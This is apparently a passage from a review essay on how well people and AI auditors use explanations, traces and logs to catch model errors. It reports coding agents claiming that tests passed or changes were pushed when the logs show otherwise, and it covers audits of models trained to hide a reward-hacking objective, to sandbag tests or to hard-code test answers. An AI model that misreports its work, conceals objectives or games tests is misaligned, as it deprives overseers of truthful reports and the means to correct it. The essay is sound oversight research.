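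ReasonDiag flags suspicious sentences by checking factual claims against the web and testing whether each conclusion follows from its premises. On 1,171 sentences from 13 reasoning chains, it found about 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of its flags were correct. The researchers accept this because checking a flagged sentence takes less work than searching the whole chain. That holds if people keep checking flags even though more than two-thirds of them are wrong. Sixteen participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 on average for helping them locate errors, but the study didn't compare them with people reading plain text, so it can't show whether the tool helped them find more errors.

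### Is the trace accurate?

Many developers read only the message that a coding agent writes when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these messages with automatic logs of what the agents had done. Of the 5,851 coding sessions by real developers that they started with, 5,115 had both a usable message and a log. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

That figure overstates the problem. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical message made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so even a perfect message of that length would score only about 7%. Summaries have to leave things out, and one such as "I updated the imports in all 12 files" may be what the developer needs to know.

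False claims in the messages are a bigger concern. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log showed that it had only searched through test files. In another, it reported pushing its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no command to do so. It is unclear how often this happens. A language model judged 35% of the claims to be unsupported by the log, but it agreed with a person on only 56% of a sample of 99 claims, and its mistakes mostly favoured the agent. The researchers rightly draw no conclusion from the 35%.

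They have firmer evidence that messages can reflect the agent's plan rather than its actions. For 2,327 sessions, they reduced the plan, the log and the message to sequences of six kinds of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. When the agent had followed its plan closely, the message tended to match the log. The further the agent had departed from the plan, the more the message resembled the plan instead (a rank correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse because each message makes so few claims, and it doesn't show that the agent meant to mislead anyone. But a developer who checks the message against the plan may only be comparing two things the agent wrote, so a match may not show what the agent did.

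Written reasoning can also be wrong when the answer is right. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on artificial maths problems for which a program can check every step. In one problem, the number of manatees in a marsh happens to equal the number of salivary glands in each manatee. A solution that adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands still gets the right total.

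The researchers trained their main model only on valid solutions. On problems at the upper limit of its training, 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid reasoning. On the hardest new problems, the share was 31.6%, or 750 of 2,376. In just over half of those 750, a reader could not find a fault without comparing the reasoning with the problem.

On these hard problems, a reviewer who rejected every answer with invalid reasoning would throw out almost a third of the right answers. The model got 1,720 of the 4,096 problems wrong, so even if its reasoning was invalid on all of those, 30% of the reviewer's rejections would be mistaken. An error in a trace is a reason to check the answer more closely, but it doesn't prove the answer wrong.

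In another test, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions that belonged to unrelated problems. It still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, though the reasoning it wrote had nothing to do with them. A model that wrote no reasoning scored 88%. These models are tiny, and the researchers warn against assuming that leading systems behave the same way. They tested whether the reasoning was valid, not whether it was faithful.

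### Misread traces and false traces

People may miss an error because they misread an accurate trace or because the trace itself is false. Both happened in the first Magentic-UI study. Three participants overlooked the estimated aquarium price, although it was available and three others noticed it. In the pizza task, one participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

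Better displays can help with the first problem. For example, highlighting the estimated price might have led more people to notice it. But a highlight or a green tick on "three items added" would have made the pizza error harder to catch, because it gives the reader another reason not to open the cart. To catch that error, the reader needs evidence that the agent didn't write, such as the website itself, an automatic log of commands or the output of a test.

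Researchers can't distinguish these failures if they record only whether people accepted a wrong answer. They also need to compare the trace with what the agent did and record, for each missed error, whether the trace contained enough information to expose it. If it usually did, the next step is to improve the display or train the reviewers. Otherwise, even a reviewer who reads every line will keep missing those errors.

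## Do explanations help people judge a whole model?

An automatic log can show whether an agent did what it claimed on one job. A company deciding whether to use the agent at all must also consider thousands of future jobs. It needs to know whether the model has a fault that will cause repeated errors, which is possible even if all the model's outputs so far are right.

One common fault is relying on a spurious cue, a feature that often appears with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. For example, if most training X-rays of arthritic knees carry a certain hospital's tag, a model may learn to use the tag instead of the joint. It will do well on similar X-rays but badly on those from other hospitals. A reviewer who checks its outputs one by one may see only correct diagnoses. An explanation could be especially useful here, because a heat map that highlights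 the tag would be a warning even on an X-ray the model got right.

### Hundreds of judgements about one fault

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two ways to test whether explanations help people judge a model. In the first, people see a faulty model's outputs, with or without explanations, and say what is wrong with it and whether they would trust it. In the second, they see explanations from two models with similar accuracy, only one of which is faulty, and choose between them. The advantage of the second test is that people can't do well just by being suspicious of everything.

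In either test, the number of faulty models limits what the researchers can conclude. Suppose 400 people judge one model that relies on a hospital tag. Of the 200 who see heat maps, 60% reject it, compared with 40% of the other 200. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 to 30 points, but it applies only to how other people would judge this same model. A tag is small and easy to highlight, and heat maps might be useless for a different fault.

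If the effect of heat maps varies between faults with a standard deviation of 20 points, the uncertainty about their average effect is:

standard error = √(20² / number of faulty models + 4.9²)

Sampling only 400 people gives a standard error of 4.9 points. If the effect of explanations also varies between faulty models with a standard deviation of 20 points, a figure invented for this example, a study with one faulty model has a standard error of 20.6 points. An estimated effect of 20 points would then have a 95% interval from about −20 to +60. Spreading the same 400 people evenly over 20 models with different faults would narrow the interval to about 7 to 33. A study with one faulty model can't estimate how much the effect really varies between models. Researchers also need to include sound models, since people who reject every model will catch every fault.

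### Planted faults

Researchers usually plant a fault so that they know what participants should find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, put every bird in a set of training photos against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The model could classify 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them, which confirmed that it had learned the scenery. The team created other faults by giving some training photos the wrong labels, resetting some of a model's weights, or testing a model on breeds it had never seen.

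In the experiment with people, 54 participants acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold models for identifying animals. They saw photos of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's labels and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings with the three kinds of heat map were 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model, 2, 2 and 3 for the one that relied on backgrounds, and 1, 2 and 1 for the one trained on wrong labels.

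Participants firmly rejected most of the faulty models, but mainly because they could see that the labels were wrong. The exception was the model with the background fault, which some participants recommended even though most noticed that its heat maps didn't highlight what they expected. In separate tests without people, heat maps did highlight the backgrounds, so the problem seems to have been how participants interpreted them. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study likewise followed a biased model whose heat map highlighted bone density.

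Everyone who gave these ratings saw heat maps, so the ratings don't show what the heat maps added. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that participants might rely less on labels in a task they know nothing about.

### When people don't know what to look for

A second experiment added a group without explanations. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three cues: a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on a cue, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. A model counted as faulty if more than 85% of those images switched to the class associated with the cue, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for each cue.

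The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. The researchers told only some of them, chosen at random, about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw heat maps, and some saw the training images that had most influenced an output. Others saw concept scores, which measure how strongly an output depends on a concept, such as "striped", that someone has defined with example images. The table gives the median ratings.

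| Shown with the outputs | Not told, sound model | Not told, faulty model | Told, sound model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the cues and saw concept scores rejected the faulty models. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations were effective for people who didn't know what to look for.

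That may be slightly too harsh. Among people who weren't told about the cues, those with heat maps or concept scores rated faulty models a point lower than sound ones, while those with only the outputs rated them the same. The explanations may have made people doubt the faulty models without rejecting them. Among people with concept scores, being told about the cues lowered both ratings by a point, which looks more like a greater willingness to reject any model than better judgement. But medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

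There are also practical reasons to think an unknown cue is harder to find. Somebody has to think of a concept before they can get a score for it, and in tests without people, the scores for other concepts looked much the same in faulty and sound models. A heat map can highlight a tag only on an image that has one. Heat maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model wasn't relying on it, so they can raise false alarms.

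Once an engineer suspects the tag, she may not need an explanation. She can paste the tag onto other X-rays and see whether the diagnoses change, as the researchers did to confirm the fault. Explanations would be more valuable if they could lead her to suspect the tag in the first place. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to do this, and proposes a measure for comparing how well different kinds reveal unknown cues. An explanation can score well on such a measure even if a person notices nothing odd about it.

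### Explanations that leave out the fault

An explanation can match a model's outputs almost perfectly and still leave out the model's worst feature. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) considered explanations that summarise a complex model as a short list of if-then rules. The usual test of such a summary is how often it gives the same output as the model. But if race can be worked out from other facts, such as a postcode, rules based on those facts can produce the same outputs as a model that uses race, without mentioning race.

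The researchers first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. They then built a model that did the opposite. They showed each of 41 students either the model's own rules or one of three summaries, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

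| Students saw | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary with only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but a gap between 9.1% and 88% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had even warned all the students that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes. However, no group saw the outputs without any rules, so the experiment can't show whether the misleading summaries made people trust the model more than they would have with no explanation.

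Lakkaraju and Bastani tested summaries of only one model, and they designed those summaries to mislead. That is enough to prove that an accurate-looking summary can mislead people, but not to estimate how often ordinary summaries do. The result matters most when the company selling a model also chooses how to explain it.

Another six students had a tool for exploring different summaries of the same model, and only one would have deployed the model. They could use the tool to check, for example, how the model treats defendants of different races. That would help someone who already suspects racial bias, but users could still miss a fault they don't think to look for.

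### Teams looking for a hidden objective

To test auditors of language models, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group, who don't know what it is, try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

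Marks and colleagues used several techniques. In one, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it hides when answering as an assistant. Another uses sparse autoencoders to search the model's internal activity.

The result shows that people can uncover a hidden objective, but four teams are far too few to show which tool helped. Even the overall success rate of 75% has a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 99%. Suppose three teams had a certain tool and only the team without it failed. Even if the tool had no effect, the one failure would be that team's one time in four. Teams also differ in skill and can combine several tools. Asking them which tool helped isn't enough to identify it, because a team that succeeded with one tool might have succeeded with another an hour later.

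Detecting even a huge improvement, from 40% of teams succeeding to 80%, would take about 23 teams with the tool and 23 without, by the sample-size formula used earlier for wrong outputs. All of them would still be looking for the same hidden objective, and a team that has learned the answer can't audit the same model again. In another game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), seeing only models' inputs and outputs wasn't enough for auditors to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

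### AI agents as auditors

Several newer evaluations use AI agents instead of human teams, because agents can repeat an audit without remembering the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, using four training procedures to plant each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every version 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

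With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool used another model to write varied texts for the audited model to complete, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that examine the model's internal activity did less well. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, and a tool meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

These averages hide large differences between models. On one version that was sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's success from 1 audit in 16 to 8 in 16. An experiment on that version alone would have made them look very effective. On the hardest versions to audit, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points. Repeating an audit 16 times gives a more precise result for one model, but finding out whether a tool works on other models requires testing it on more of them.

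Even useful evidence often didn't help the agent. In one model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the test answers, sparse autoencoders identified a pattern related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. In other audits, it ignored a useful tool or followed false leads.

The agent's results aren't evidence about human readers, so they shouldn't be compared with those of the testers who saw suspicious heat maps and recommended the model anyway. The same limit applies to the language model's judgments in the toxicity audit. A person might be quicker to see what the programming pattern meant, or might give up after reading fifty similar descriptions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also scores tools by how much they help an AI agent, and notes that success with planted behaviours may not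 carry over to ones that arise naturally.

Some recent studies do involve people. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked which of an image model's concepts were spurious, but the study had only six sessions. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a user study of a tool for examining language models. The sessions were short, and the study collected only subjective ratings.

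If companies leave audits to AI agents, somebody will still have to decide whether to believe the agent's report. That person will need a way to check the report against the model's behaviour, for instance by rerunning the prompts that reportedly exposed the fault. This could confirm a fault the agent found, but it would do little to reveal one the agent missed.
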